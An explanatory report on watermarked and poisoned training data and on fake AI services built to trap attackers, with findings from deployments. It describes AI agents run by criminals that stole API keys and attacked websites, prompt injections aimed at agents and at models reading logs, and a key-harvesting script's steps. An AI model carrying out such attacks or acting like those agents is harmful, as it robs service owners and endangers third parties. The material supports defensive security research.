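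The team tested this on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. With 1% of the pictures marked, they report detecting the mark with a result that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries, and with no noticeable loss of accuracy. When they trained on only the centre of each picture instead of random crops, they could not detect the mark at 1%, but they could at 5%. With random crops, they could also detect it in other types of network, though for one type the evidence at 1% was weaker, with a result that chance would produce about once in 140 tries.

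All of those tests require the suspect model's weights. If the owner could see only the model's loss on each picture, about 20% of the data had to be marked. Marking 2% was enough when the owner could see the full probabilities for every category, because the owner could train a copy of the model on those probabilities and examine the copy's weights.

Sablayrolles and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to remove the mark, and said a statistical analysis of the features would probably reveal it. Other researchers have since developed *Mendata* (2023), a method for purifying manipulated training data whose targets include these marks.

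*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) extends the idea to text by having a language model write watermarked pairs of instructions and answers. At each step, the preceding words determine a secret quarter of the vocabulary, and the program makes those words more likely. A second model fine-tuned on the pairs shows a detectable trace of the same bias. Because the bias runs throughout the text, the owner doesn't need a repeated passage that a duplicate filter could delete. But the method only works for text written by a model, which makes up some of a laboratory's fine-tuning data and little of what it collects from the web.

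### Planted data that caught copiers

The best-known successes involve companies that displayed copied material, which is much easier to recognise than the material's influence on a trained model. In 2010 Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was using its results, because Bing was returning the same pages for unusual misspellings even when it did not correct the spelling. According to Search Engine Land's *Google*, an article based on a briefing from the company, Google invented about 100 nonsense queries, such as "hiybbprqag", and wrote code to put an unrelated page at the top of its results for each one. About 20 engineers then searched for the queries at home in Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar on, and clicked the top result. Within two weeks, Bing was showing the planted pages for seven to nine of the queries.

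Because the queries were meaningless and the pages irrelevant, the matches could not be coincidence, and fewer than ten were enough to show that Bing's results came from Google. It was more debatable how Bing had got them. Microsoft said that it used browsing data from people who had opted in, as one signal among many. The trap is consistent with that explanation, since Google's engineers had sent the clicks through Microsoft's software. It also shows little about ordinary searches, for which Bing had other evidence. According to NDTV's *Google accuses Bing of copying its search results*, a Microsoft vice president called the trap "a spy-novelesque stunt", while Google compared its queries to marked bills.

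Reddit used the same comparison fifteen years later. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of using Reddit posts that other companies had scraped from Google's search results. Reddit had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. PPC Land's *Reddit sues data scrapers and Perplexity over unauthorized content access* reports that Perplexity's answer engine was reproducing the post's contents within hours.

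The test post shows where Perplexity got material for its answers but, unlike a training marker, not what any model learned from. A model can't usually be retrained within hours, so the answer engine almost certainly looked the post up. The post also can't show that the copying was illegal, which is what the companies are arguing about. SerpApi (2026), one of the scraping companies, says that it read publicly available Google pages and that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts. On 31 July 2026 the judge largely declined to dismiss the case, according to Weld (2026), in *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. He did reject the claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, as Punto Informatico's *Reddit contro Perplexity e SerpApi, la causa può proseguire* reports, and Reddit still has to prove the others.

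### Data that spoils a stolen copy

Markers don't help if a thief uses the data privately and the owner never sees the results. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes filling the data with false facts that only the owner can remove. Its system, AURA, protects knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A language model can look up these links to answer questions.

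AURA first finds a small set of items that touches every link in the graph, so that the fakes can affect every fact. It then uses one program to add plausible false links to these items and a language model to invent new items that fit in with their neighbours. AURA keeps the fakes that change the answers most. Every entry, real or fake, carries an encrypted tag, and the owner's system uses a secret key to read the tags and discard the fakes before they reach the language model.

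Wang and colleagues simulated a theft using four public question sets and four language models. Without the key, the systems gave wrong answers to about 95% of the questions they had answered correctly from the clean graph. With the key, the answers were the same as before and took at most 14% longer. The team also tried to clean a stolen graph with a program trained on the original graph, an advantage no real thief would have. The program removed 19.8% of the fakes, and the system still failed on 82% of the questions.

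These are strong results, but they come from the inventors' own simulation. AURA adds false facts and leaves the true ones in place, so a graph may give a film two release years. A thief who notices several such contradictions will know that someone has tampered with the data. Wang and colleagues didn't test human experts, reasoning that a thief who could afford them could build the graph without stealing it. But a thief could have an expert check just the few answers that matter, at least where other sources exist. Facts from a company's secret experiments may have no other source, so AURA should protect them better.

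The key is another weak point because the server that answers staff questions needs it. An intruder who controls that server may be able to take both the graph and the key. Wang and colleagues assume that the key stays safe. They acknowledge that an insider could ask the working system a great many questions and rebuild the graph from its correct answers, but they expect ordinary monitoring to notice this. AURA also raises no alarm, so the owner may never learn about a theft.

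### False pages for web scrapers

Some websites feed false data to bots that collect their pages for AI companies. Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?* describes "infinite content mazes", which generate page after page of plausible nonsense, each linking to more. The site sends suspected bots into the maze and keeps people out. A bot that stays there wastes computing time, and training on the pages may make a model worse.

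Simon Wistow, a co-founder of Fastly, which sells such defences, argues that they don't have to stop every scraper. Scraping is profitable because each page costs almost nothing to collect, and he thinks some companies would have to give up if it became expensive enough. He says some large online shops have had initial success but doesn't name them. Frederick Jahn, co-founder of the AI company Centennal, calls the idea a gimmick. He argues that mazes are easy to recognise and that well-disguised scrapers never enter a maze because the site classifies them as human visitors.

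Jahn's objection about disguise seems hard to answer. A site has to identify a bot before sending it into the maze, and at that point it could block the bot instead. The maze is better than blocking only if the bot's owner loses more than the site spends. Digiday gives the example of a bot that reads 20 million false pages in five days, or about 46 a second. The site has to generate all of those pages. Neither man gives measurements. The effect on models is even less certain, because a developer who filters out low-quality text may remove the nonsense before training.

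### Keeping fakes out of the owner's own models

The more convincing a fake is, the more harm it can do if the owner trains on it by mistake. A program that gathers training data may take everything in a folder, including a decoy dataset. This hardly matters if the decoy is renamed public text, but if it contains plausible false facts, the owner's model may learn them. AURA carries a similar risk, since an employee who connects a new tool to the graph without the filter will get the same wrong answers as a thief.

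A list of decoys to skip would prevent such accidents, but an intruder who found the list could use it to avoid the decoys. Blocking the accounts that run training jobs from reading the decoys is safer. A job that tries to load one then fails and sets off the alarm, so staff learn about the mistake before training starts.

Markers are harder to keep out of training because they are part of the real data. They seem to do little damage to the model. In the copyright trap experiment, the books with traps made up less than 0.04% of the training text. The greater danger is that training on them can weaken the evidence of theft. If a laboratory trains on its own marked data, its model may pass the mark to any model trained on its answers, as the mark in Sablayrolles and colleagues' pictures passed from one model to its copy. A suspect could then say the mark came from the laboratory's public model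 rather than a stolen dataset. To rule this out, the laboratory has to remove the markers before its own training runs, which means keeping a record of them where an intruder can't find it.

The laboratory can check for accidents by measuring exposure on its own model, since it has all the probabilities it needs. A high score for a marker it meant to remove would show that the marker had stayed in the training data.

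## The case for fake AI services, and how they are built

Fake models, keys and data detect thieves who have already reached something private. Defenders put a fake AI service on the open internet, where anyone can find it, mainly to learn how attackers behave. The researchers who build these services argue that attacks on AI services are still poorly understood. Hammouchi and Lenzini, who designed InferD, point out that most known attacks on AI systems, such as planting false passages in a model's document store, come from controlled experiments. Lists of software flaws describe what an attacker could do to a server, which may differ from what attackers actually do. People who expose a real server by mistake are unlikely to provide this information, because they are probably not studying its logs.

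An ordinary web honeypot doesn't help much either. In Cobalt's *Building Honey-AI, Part 1*, the security engineer Adam Toscher says he wanted to learn from his own honeypot whether visitors were testing stolen keys, looking for tools they could reach through MCP, or trying to extract a model's hidden instructions. A generic fake website would log a request for a list of models as a request for an unknown page and return an error, and the visitor would leave.

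Hammouchi and Lenzini concede that public fake services provide no information about tampered software packages or intruders inside a company's own network.

### Answering like a model without running one

An attacker usually wants an AI service to do work, such as answering a prompt, downloading a model, fetching a web page or running a tool. A fake service has to respond as if it had done the work. If it does the work, its owner pays for the attacker's computing and may help them attack somebody else.

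Hammouchi and Lenzini call their solution "deception without inference", where inference means running a model to produce an answer. InferD sends only replies that its designers wrote in advance, and it logs what each visitor tried to make it do. If a visitor tells it to download a model, it sends a well-formed reply and records the model's name, but downloads nothing.

InferD has 40 to 60 prepared answers for requests to generate text, and 15 to 20 versions of the list of models. Some programs ask for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, so InferD also stores ready-made lists in the usual lengths. Before sending a reply, it changes a few details, such as the request's identification number, the reported token count and a few words of the text, so that two identical requests get slightly different replies.

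This only delays when a visitor notices the repetition. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect repeats once a visitor has sent more prompts than there are prepared answers. However, if InferD picks answers at random, repeats will start much sooner, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. With 50 answers, the chance of a repeat passes 50% at the ninth prompt and 90% at the fifteenth.

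### Services with open ports and services with keys

InferD imitates 14 services on one server. Nine are programs that organisations run themselves, which scanners find by looking for open ports. The other five are interfaces that normally require a key. Hammouchi and Lenzini separate the two groups because each attracts different attackers. On the open ports, it is useful to record what visitors look for and which flaws they try to exploit, rather than whose key they hold.

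Besides Ollama and Jupyter, the fakes include:

| Service | What the real one does | What the fake can record |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Runs models for many users at once | Requests that try to make the server run code |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to many model providers | Attempts to run commands or misuse the providers' keys |
| Qdrant | Stores text for a model to search | Attempts to copy the text or add false passages |
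| MLflow | Tracks training runs | Password guesses and searches for experiments |
| Gradio | Puts a web page in front of a model | Prompts that try to override the model's instructions |
| OpenClaw | Runs an AI agent | Attempts to gain administrator control |
| Assistants interface | Keeps a conversation going over many requests | The tools a visitor wants the model to use |

Putting all of these services on one machine is convenient but looks suspicious. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of honeypots and language models by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, lists too many unrelated services at one address among the common signs of a honeypot. Toscher argues instead that an AI honeypot should appear to offer many services, because attackers try many interfaces before they know what they have found. He is probably right about automated scanners, which often check only one or two ports. But a person who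 checked every port would find a very odd collection, which the owner could avoid by dividing the services among several rented servers.

### Bait for known flaws

Some attackers skip the conversation and send a request that exploits a known flaw. InferD captures these requests by imitating the vulnerable interfaces without their flaws. One such interface is Ollama's download command. In older versions, an attacker could tell Ollama to fetch a model from the attacker's server and use a specially written file path to take over the machine. InferD's imitation accepts and records the address the attacker supplies.

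Two more concern LiteLLM. One flaw made LiteLLM forward a request, along with the owner's key for a model provider, to an address the attacker chose. The other involves a function that tests whether an MCP tool works by starting whatever program the request names, so anyone who can reach the function can run a program on the server. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* also reports attacks on this function.

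To catch new attacks as well as known ones, InferD flags any request that contains program code, command-line symbols, an unexpected web address or a suspicious file path, and saves it for later study. In its first trial, this check caught an attack program that matched no single known flaw. The fake Jupyter server flagged the code that visitors submitted but didn't save it, which Hammouchi and Lenzini plan to fix.

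### Tool calls that go nowhere

A visitor to an MCP server usually connects, asks for a list of its tools and then calls one. Toscher's honeypot, Honey-AI, imitates a company's internal MCP server and records each step. A visitor who asks for the list may only be curious, but calling a tool named "run_shell" or "get_secrets", or asking for the file in which an application keeps its passwords, shows what the visitor wants.

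InferD imitates the opening exchange, client registration and the issuing of an access token. It does not execute the tool calls it receives, but it tracks each session, so the log records the calls in order, with everything the visitor supplied.

A company can also use a fake MCP server as an internal alarm by adding a decoy entry for it to an AI assistant's settings. *Decoy MCP server honeypot* suggests a tempting name such as "vault". An intruder on a developer's computer who tries to connect to "vault" sets off the alarm.

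### Tracing a stolen key

InferD checks every key a visitor presents against a list of keys its owner has planted elsewhere. If one matches, the owner knows where the visitor found it. InferD also puts a marker in some of its replies to visitors who use planted keys. If the marker later turns up in a new request, Hammouchi and Lenzini take this as evidence that the visitor fed the reply to a language model, which repeated it. But a simple program that saves replies and sends them back would also return the marker, so the marker proves only that somebody reused the reply.

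The planted key also has to lead thieves to the fake service. A thief who finds a made-up OpenAI key will normally try it with OpenAI, just as they would try a made-up AWS key with AWS. It would be better to plant the key in a settings file that also gives the fake's address, since companies that send their requests through a gateway list the gateway's address in the same way. Nobody used a planted key in Hammouchi and Lenzini's trial, and they concluded that they would have to put keys where thieves look.

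Honey-AI puts the keys in fake settings files and in replies from the fake services, and records each one it issues. If a visitor comes back and uses a key, Toscher counts this as confirmed theft, which is much stronger evidence than a visit to the page that displayed it. He also puts unique links in the fake files. When somebody opens a link, Honey-AI logs their IP address, their software and how long ago it issued the link.

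Honey-AI also offers fake versions of the instruction files that AI coding assistants look for, such as "CLAUDE.md", and a fake command line with more planted keys in its history. It links visits from the same network address, so its owner can see, for example, that someone tested a key, tried the MCP server and then attempted to log in. It also records the headers that OpenAI's programming tools add to each request, which can reveal the visitor's programming language and operating system.

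### How a container can hide the attacker's address

Many of these fakes run in containers, as Docker's packages are called. According to Hammouchi and Lenzini, the ordinary way of connecting a container to the internet can ruin the data without any warning. It works as follows:

1. Docker gives the container a private network of its own, which outsiders can't reach directly.
2. A visitor connects to the host machine. A small helper program accepts the connection and opens a second one to the container.
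3. The honeypot sees only the second connection, which comes from the private network's gateway, so it logs the gateway's address.

Every entry in the log then shows the same source address. No error appears, but the owner can't tell how many visitors there were or which country an attack came from. Docker can also forward traffic with the original address intact, so not every container has this problem. An owner can check by connecting from a known outside address and seeing whether the log records it.

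InferD avoids the problem by using the host's network directly. For its fake commercial services, a separate program on the same machine handles encryption and passes on each request with the visitor's address in a header. InferD uses the address in that header only when the request comes from its own machine, because otherwise visitors could forge it.

### Stopping attacks on other people

Attackers often include a web address in a request, hoping the server will fetch it. If a bug made a fake service do so, the service would be helping to attack someone else. InferD contains no code for fetching addresses or running tools, but Hammouchi and Lenzini didn't want that to be the only safeguard.

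They run all the fakes under one operating system user account and add a firewall rule that blocks new outgoing connections from that account. The fakes can still reply to visitors because the replies use connections the visitors opened. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the rule even if one of the fakes has a bug. The rule also covers any new fake that runs under the same account. It is necessary because containers can normally make any outgoing connection, and Docker can bypass the simpler firewall tools that many administrators use.

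The rule does allow connections within the machine itself, so on a server that looks up hostnames through a local helper program, a bug could still send a DNS query to the outside. The leak is small, but some attackers use such queries to check whether an attack has worked.

### Ollure's sessions and delays

Elzer and colleagues put more effort into imitating a single program, Ollama. Their fake server, Ollure, has low- and medium-interaction versions.

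The medium-interaction version tells visitors apart by network address and the name their software reports. For each visitor, it records the model in use and keeps a separate list of models. If a visitor deletes a model, it disappears from their list, whereas the low-interaction version confirms the deletion but still lists the model. However, a real Ollama server has one list for everyone, so an attacker could detect the difference by creating a model from one address and looking for it from another.

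To answer prompts, this version also has a dictionary of common questions with prepared answers. The team added the rules for repeated phrases and simple sums because it had often seen such requests. Some visitors also asked it to reverse a random string of letters, which would need another rule.

Ollure also waits before it answers. Elzer and colleagues sent ten requests of each type to find realistic response times, and then added these delays:

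| Request | Delay |
|---|---|
| Most requests for information | 91–152 milliseconds |
| Starting a model | 281–357 milliseconds |
| Answering a prompt | 2.1–2.9 seconds |
| Switching to a model that is not in memory | a further 52–54 seconds |
| Downloading a model already on the list | 0.5–2 seconds |
| Downloading a new model with 8 billion weights | 512 seconds |

Download time increases with the size of the model, so a model with 70 billion weights would take more than an hour. These delays make Ollure more convincing than a fake that answers everything instantly, but they don't suit every location. In Ollama's usual compressed format, a model with 8 billion weights is about five gigabytes, so downloading it in 512 seconds requires about 80 megabits per second. That is believable for a small office but slow for a rented cloud server. The delay when switching models may also be too regular,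 since a real server loads a small model faster than a large one.

### Putting a real model behind the fake

A language model can also write the replies. Splunk, a company that makes security software, tried this with a fake Linux server called DECEIVE. Splunk's *Introducing DECEIVE* explains that the owner writes a short description of the machine, for example that it belongs to a video game developer and contains realistic source files. The model then invents the output of every command a visitor types, and summarises the session when the visitor leaves. The owner would otherwise have to install the system, create accounts and fill it with believable files by hand. Splunk calls DECEIVE a proof of concept and has not tested it extensively for security flaws. Cisco Talos' *AI powered honeypots turning the tables on malicious AI agents* describes a similar design, in which a simulated flaw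 lets the attacker in and a model answers their commands.

A fake service run by a live model can keep a visitor engaged for much longer than one that follows fixed rules. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) built fake versions of 16 ordinary web applications and had AI hacking agents attack them. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the fakes with a live model and 30.7 to those with fixed rules. People may be harder to convince. *VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025) tested its fakes on 89 people, and only about 30% of those who got the model-driven command line thought it was real.

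Hammouchi and Lenzini rejected a live model for InferD, for reasons that are not equally strong. They argue that a live model costs money, responds at varying speeds, gives replies that researchers can't reproduce, and could itself be attacked.

The argument about delay is the weakest. A real language model takes seconds to answer, so a fake model server can be slow without looking odd. Vero and colleagues found that live models took between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds to answer, and that the hacking agents often gave slowness as a reason for suspicion, but they were imitating web applications, which normally answer in a fraction of a second. For a fake model server, answering too fast is more suspicious. Hammouchi and Lenzini admit that answering within milliseconds gives InferD away, and suggest adding realistic delays, as Ollure does.

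Whether a honeypot costs more to run than to attack depends on the attacker. In Vero and colleagues' tests, the attackers were paying for their own language models and spent on average 3.5 times as much as the honeypots cost to run. But a simple script can send thousands of prompts for almost nothing and run up the owner's bill, which Bridges and colleagues call a "denial-of-wallet" attack. They also cite an experiment with fake command lines in which 99.2% of the activity came from simple scanning scripts, for which a live model is a waste of money.

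The danger of abuse is the best reason to avoid a live model in this kind of honeypot. DECEIVE uses a language model only to imitate the Linux server its visitors want, but visitors to a fake Ollama server want the model itself. If it works, they can use it for free and may have it write fraudulent emails or malicious code. The owner could limit the damage by choosing a small model and capping the length of its answers, but visitors could then tell from a few hard questions that it isn't the large model on the list.

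Prepared answers also make research easier. Two visitors who send the same request get much the same reply, so any difference in what they do next comes from the visitors rather than from varying replies, which a live model might produce.

### Combining the two

A honeypot can use prepared answers for most requests and a live model for the rest. Bridges and colleagues found that designs for model-driven honeypots are converging on this arrangement. A filter handles scanners, repeated requests and simple commands, and passes only unfamiliar requests to the model. This lowers the cost and protects the model from floods of requests.

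Such a combination is hard to get right. Vero and colleagues tested two versions against Gemini CLI, Google's AI agent for programmers. With a live model alone, the typical delay was 2.5 seconds and the agent identified the honeypot in 38% of runs. When the honeypot used fixed templates for some replies, the delay rose to 4.4 seconds, because another model had to decide when to use them, and detection was almost unchanged at 41%. When it reused replies from earlier sessions, the delay stayed at 2.5 seconds but detection rose to 59%. The agent also mistook many real applications for honeypots, so the differences between versions are more informative than the percentages. A likely problem with reused replies is that they can contradict what the visitor has already done.

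A fake model server may be an easier case, because many prompts don't depend on earlier ones. Rules like Ollure's could answer the common test questions, and a small model could answer the rest, up to a daily limit. Elzer and colleagues mention a small model as a possible next step but have not built one.

A live model can also be attacked when it only reads the logs, because an attacker can write a request that tells the model to ignore it or report it as harmless. Elzer and colleagues describe HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón that imitates OpenAI, Anthropic, Ollama, Hugging Face and an interface called ClawBot. Its designers concentrated on a series of steps in which a language model analyses the attacks, and they built in defences against such instructions. Honey-AI first sorts its traffic with fixed rules, which don't follow instructions in the text, and can run a language model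 over the results afterwards. The session summaries in DECEIVE seem vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### How a visitor can recognise the fakes

Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge InferD's weaknesses. The table compares them with the weaknesses of Ollure and of a hypothetical fake service that runs a small live model.

| Test | InferD | Ollure, medium interaction | Fake with a small live model |
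|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a simple sum | No correct answer, except by luck | Correct answer | Usually a correct answer |
| Ask a question that needs reasoning | No reasoning | No reasoning | Some reasoning, but less than the advertised model |
| Send many different prompts | Answers soon repeat | Prepared answers repeat | Little repetition |
| Time the answers | Far too fast | Realistic range | Real delays, perhaps too short for a large model |
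| Tell it to fetch a file from the visitor's server | No request arrives | No request arrives | No request arrives, if the owner blocks outgoing traffic |

The first test matters more than Hammouchi and Lenzini expected. They accept that InferD can't reason because they think only a small minority of visitors will check. But simple sums were the most common kind of prompt that Elzer and colleagues recorded. Although a few persistent visitors may have sent most of these, a fake that can't multiply seven by eight is likely to lose some visitors at the first question. Ollure's rule for sums is an easy fix.

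Less obvious signs can also reveal a fake. A fake version of OpenAI's service may send its headers in a different order from the real one, and its security certificate won't name OpenAI. InferD logs the technical details of each connection so that its owner can look for such differences.

The test in the last row is the hardest to pass. Spammers, who hid behind other people's servers, were already using it in 2004, according to Bridges and colleagues. A program called Honeypot Hunter asked each server to connect back to the spammer's own machine. If the server reported success but no connection arrived, it was a honeypot. To pass, a fake would have to make connections on an attacker's orders, which InferD's firewall rule prevents. Hammouchi and Lenzini prefer to keep the rule and lose visitors who run the test. The most careful attackers will therefore tend to leave early, and the logs will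 undercount them.

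## What fake AI services have recorded

Fake AI services have recorded several hundred thousand contacts since late 2025, although the most careful attackers probably left early. Most visitors were programs that requested a list of a server's models and then left. A minority tried to run models at somebody else's expense, mine cryptocurrency, steal keys or attack other people's websites.

### What the totals count

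GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, reports 91,403 "attack sessions" on its fake Ollama servers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports about 35,000 from honeypots belonging to Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Zenity Labs, the research arm of another AI security company, ran fakes of Ollama, LiteLLM, OpenClaw and LangServe, a program that puts AI applications online. The table lists these companies' honeypots with three academic deployments. The figures for HIVE-AI come from Elzer and colleagues.

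| Deployment | What it imitated | Dates | Total, in the operator's own unit | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Ollama | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 attack sessions | 64 in the two campaigns it describes |
| Pillar Security | Model servers and MCP servers | December 2025 to January 2026 | About 35,000 attack sessions | – |
| Zenity Labs | Four AI programs, on several clouds | 22 February to 3 June 2026 | About 60,000 requests checking for a reply and 31,000 for lists of models | More than 1,400 |
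| HIVE-AI | Five AI interfaces, at one site | 20 days | 16,682 attack requests | 1,229 |
| InferD | 14 services, on one server | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 requests | 2,342 |
| Ollure | Ollama, on four servers | 29 June to 20 September 2026 (84 days) | 290,887 interactions | 2,793 |

These totals can't be reliably compared or added together because operators count activity in different units and each decides what to call an attack. Half an hour of activity by one visitor might count as one session or 500 requests.

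GreyNoise attributes 80,469 of its sessions, or 88%, to two IP addresses active for eleven days. The five most common prompts it lists appear 88,570 times in total, so a session may contain more than one prompt, but the company also calls the 80,000 sessions requests. Its total of attack sessions includes another campaign that it thinks was probably the work of security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

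Zenity's own figures differ. Its researchers counted about 91,000 requests that only looked for models or checked that they worked, but *Proof Over Prediction*, also from Zenity, gives the network's total as "nearly 10,000 attack attempts", which must leave out most of those requests.

Ollure's results show that a honeypot isn't necessarily better because it records more interactions. The two low-interaction servers recorded 203,303 interactions and the two medium-interaction servers 87,584, though about 1,800 addresses contacted each pair. Elzer and colleagues associate the difference with programs that kept retrying. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the typical address sent two or three.

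The number of addresses is a steadier measure than the totals, varying by a factor of about two among the three academic deployments rather than 17. However, one attacker can use many addresses, and the deployments ran for different lengths of time.

Adding GreyNoise's total to Pillar's would also count one scanner twice. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses, with 30,514 sessions, belongs to a block of addresses that Cohen and Fogel link to the operation named in their report's title. In a longer version of the report, they attribute Pillar's 35,000 sessions to several groups, not only to that operation. By late January, a separate group looking for MCP servers produced 60% of the traffic.

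Counts from a single operator are better evidence of a trend. Amazon's MadPot network runs tens of thousands of decoys. According to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026), it recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against all other technologies rose by 80%. Such a count can grow because the operator adds decoys or learns to recognise more attacks. The time before a new decoy is first attacked depends less on the size of the network. Half of Amazon's new AI decoys are now attacked within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier.

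### A census of reachable models

About 79% of the requests to Ollure were for information about the service or its models, such as the version number or the list of models. Another 19% were prompts or requests for embeddings, and just over 1% were attempts to download, create, delete or upload a model. InferD's traffic was similar. Hammouchi and Lenzini report that 64% of the requests were for a list of models or the server's front page, and that 71% of addresses sent only one request.

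Most of the prompts were tests too. Starting on 28 December 2025, the two addresses GreyNoise reported sent requests for more than 73 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The senders were probably looking for misconfigured gateways that would let a stranger use a company's paid account. The most common prompt was "hi", sent 32,716 times, followed by "How many states are there in the United States?", sent 27,778 times. A longer version that also asked for the date and the model's name appeared 17,979 times.

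GreyNoise thinks that these questions were meant to identify the model without setting off an alarm. The question about states suits this purpose for several reasons that follow from how language models work:

- Any sensible answer shows that the server runs a model for strangers. A server that requires a key returns an error instead.
- The right answer is always 50, so a program can check it automatically. A fake that sends the same greeting to everyone fails.
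- Models word their answers differently. One may reply with just the number, while another adds that Washington, D.C. is not a state. A program that has collected answers from known models can look for the closest match.

The additional questions narrow the choice further. A model doesn't know today's date unless someone supplies it, so a wrong date hints at when its training data ends. The name a model gives is less reliable, because models sometimes give the wrong one. GreyNoise also recorded 2,024 requests to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Language models read text in pieces of several letters, and weaker ones have often miscounted, so the answer helps to tell a strong model from a weak one.

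Elzer and colleagues used similar questions to set Ollure's delays, but Ollure's visitors favored arithmetic, sending 31,639 sums through the main prompt interface. Some of the visitors' other tests were harder for a fake to pass. Of 1,536 requests to reverse a string of letters, 1,531 each used a different string, so stored answers would be useless. Another 144 requests asked the model to remember a word or to repeat it later.

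This census may be the first stage of an attack. GreyNoise believes the two addresses it recorded belong to a professional group that was building a list of targets, because both had previously been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws. That is good evidence of hostile intent, but it doesn't show what the group did with the list. Wiz recorded a census and an attack in the same sessions on fake LiteLLM gateways that still had the default password. Visitors asked each model for its name and searched the program's memory for the gateway's master key.

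### Free use and resale

Zenity describes the clearest cases of LLMjacking. One group had used up its paid credit with a model provider and was running a team of AI agents, five of them active, through one of Zenity's decoys. Error logs showed that the group had set up the decoy as a backup in its normal system. Another visitor accidentally revealed the history of their software project and their scanning programs by sending a live session through a decoy.

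Ollure received 3,832 requests to download models, from 45 addresses. More than half were for what looked like test models, probably to find out whether the server accepted commands from strangers, but 501 were for abliterated models, which don't refuse requests. Elzer and colleagues found only 19 harmful prompts in all, including requests for a methamphetamine recipe.

In another 172 requests, the sender told the model to pretend to be a more capable one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. The sender's motive is unknown, but a reseller may have wanted to pass off a free model as an expensive one.

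Cohen and Fogel describe a resale business with three stages. Scanners first look for open AI services. On average two to eight hours later, computers linked to the website silver.inc test the services by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and checking the quality of their answers. The website then sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below normal prices, and takes payment through PayPal or in cryptocurrency.

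Pillar's honeypots recorded the scanning and the tests. The connection to the shop depends on shared infrastructure, and a test from the shop's network does not prove that the shop sold access to the tested server. Buying access from the shop and seeing the buyer's requests arrive at a honeypot would be much stronger evidence.

People using a hijacked server may also not know that it is hijacked. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a honeypot that somebody added to a service offering "free" language models. The honeypot received a real session from an AI coding assistant, including the conversation history, the contents of files and a list of the tools on the user's computer, which left the operator with a stranger's private data. Anyone who touches a honeypot is normally suspect, but this user may have been an ordinary programmer looking for a free model.

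Amazon learned much more from a similar mistake by attackers. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that AI agents sent requests to Amazon's MadPot decoys, which imitated model gateways. The agents ran on ARTEX, a program that uses AI agents to plan and carry out break-ins. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent's program usually sends a record of the agent's work with each one. The decoys therefore received the agents' notes on their campaigns.

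According to those notes, the agents broke into AI applications, took their keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The agents found more keys using models billed to the keys in this pool. The agents' operators told them to go through countries in a fixed order and to grade each key by what it could reach. The notes listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon warns that the agents may not have broken into all of them. The campaign began on 3 October 2026, and Amazon says it disrupted it on 5 November.

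### Mining, begging and attacks on other people

Attackers can also use an AI server's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Akamai describes an attack on its fake Ollama server in which a request to create a new model contained instructions to download and run an installer. The installer delivered a back door and a program that mines Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency. To avoid attention, the miner used at most half of the processor, and its name resembled that of a Linux system component. If it stopped, a scheduled task restarted it within 15 minutes. Ollure recorded attempts to deliver miners through the same model-creation command.

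Wiz followed some attacks further because its honeypots let commands run. Attackers sent prompts telling an AI agent to look up a unique hostname. If the agent obeyed, the query reached the attackers' server and showed them that they could control the machine. In the successful sessions, the attackers ended by installing a cryptocurrency miner. On one decoy, they hid the miner in a folder called ".claude", where an administrator would expect to find files from Anthropic's coding assistant.

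Other visitors wanted to use the model to reach people. In 27 requests to Ollure, they tried to insert a message in which the sender claimed to have found a flaw in the system and asked for a bitcoin donation, a practice known as begware. Someone else tried to install a character called Drakonchik, a "little dragon" with a soul, with instructions to recruit students and researchers for an AI institute.

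Attackers can also use a hijacked model to attack somebody else. Zenity reports that an intruder connected Strix, an AI agent that tests websites for security flaws, to one of Zenity's decoys and aimed the agent at a French online shop. The agent's instructions were to work for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents that connects models to databases and other tools. An attacker stole the credentials stored there and then tried to use the decoy's AI agent to help with further attacks.

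Elzer and colleagues saw no such attacks on third parties in 84 days. An agent like Strix needs a model that can reason, so it was unlikely to use Ollure for long.

### The program that searched for keys

LiteLLM attracts thieves because it holds an organisation's keys for several model providers. Zenity recorded almost 3,000 requests, from more than 20 addresses, that tried to make LiteLLM send its keys to an attacker's server. In April 2026, developers disclosed another serious flaw, and attackers began trying to exploit it within five days.

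The best-documented attempt took place on InferD. Three addresses sent 601 requests to its fake LiteLLM service, all aimed at the functions for testing an MCP tool, which can start any program that a request names. Each request named Python and supplied a long script in an encoded form. Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded the script without running it and found that it was a program for collecting keys. On a real server, it would work as follows:

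1. It reads the settings of every running program, starting with LiteLLM, and looks for about 80 names under which organisations commonly store keys.
2. It opens LiteLLM's configuration file and the folders where servers often keep secrets.
3. It searches for text that begins like a known type of key, in about two dozen formats. This finds keys stored under unexpected names.
4. It asks the cloud provider's internal information service for the machine's own identity token.
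5. It uses the token to open password stores such as HashiCorp Vault and Azure Key Vault.
6. It puts everything it has found into the description of an invented tool, which LiteLLM returns to the attacker as the result of the test.

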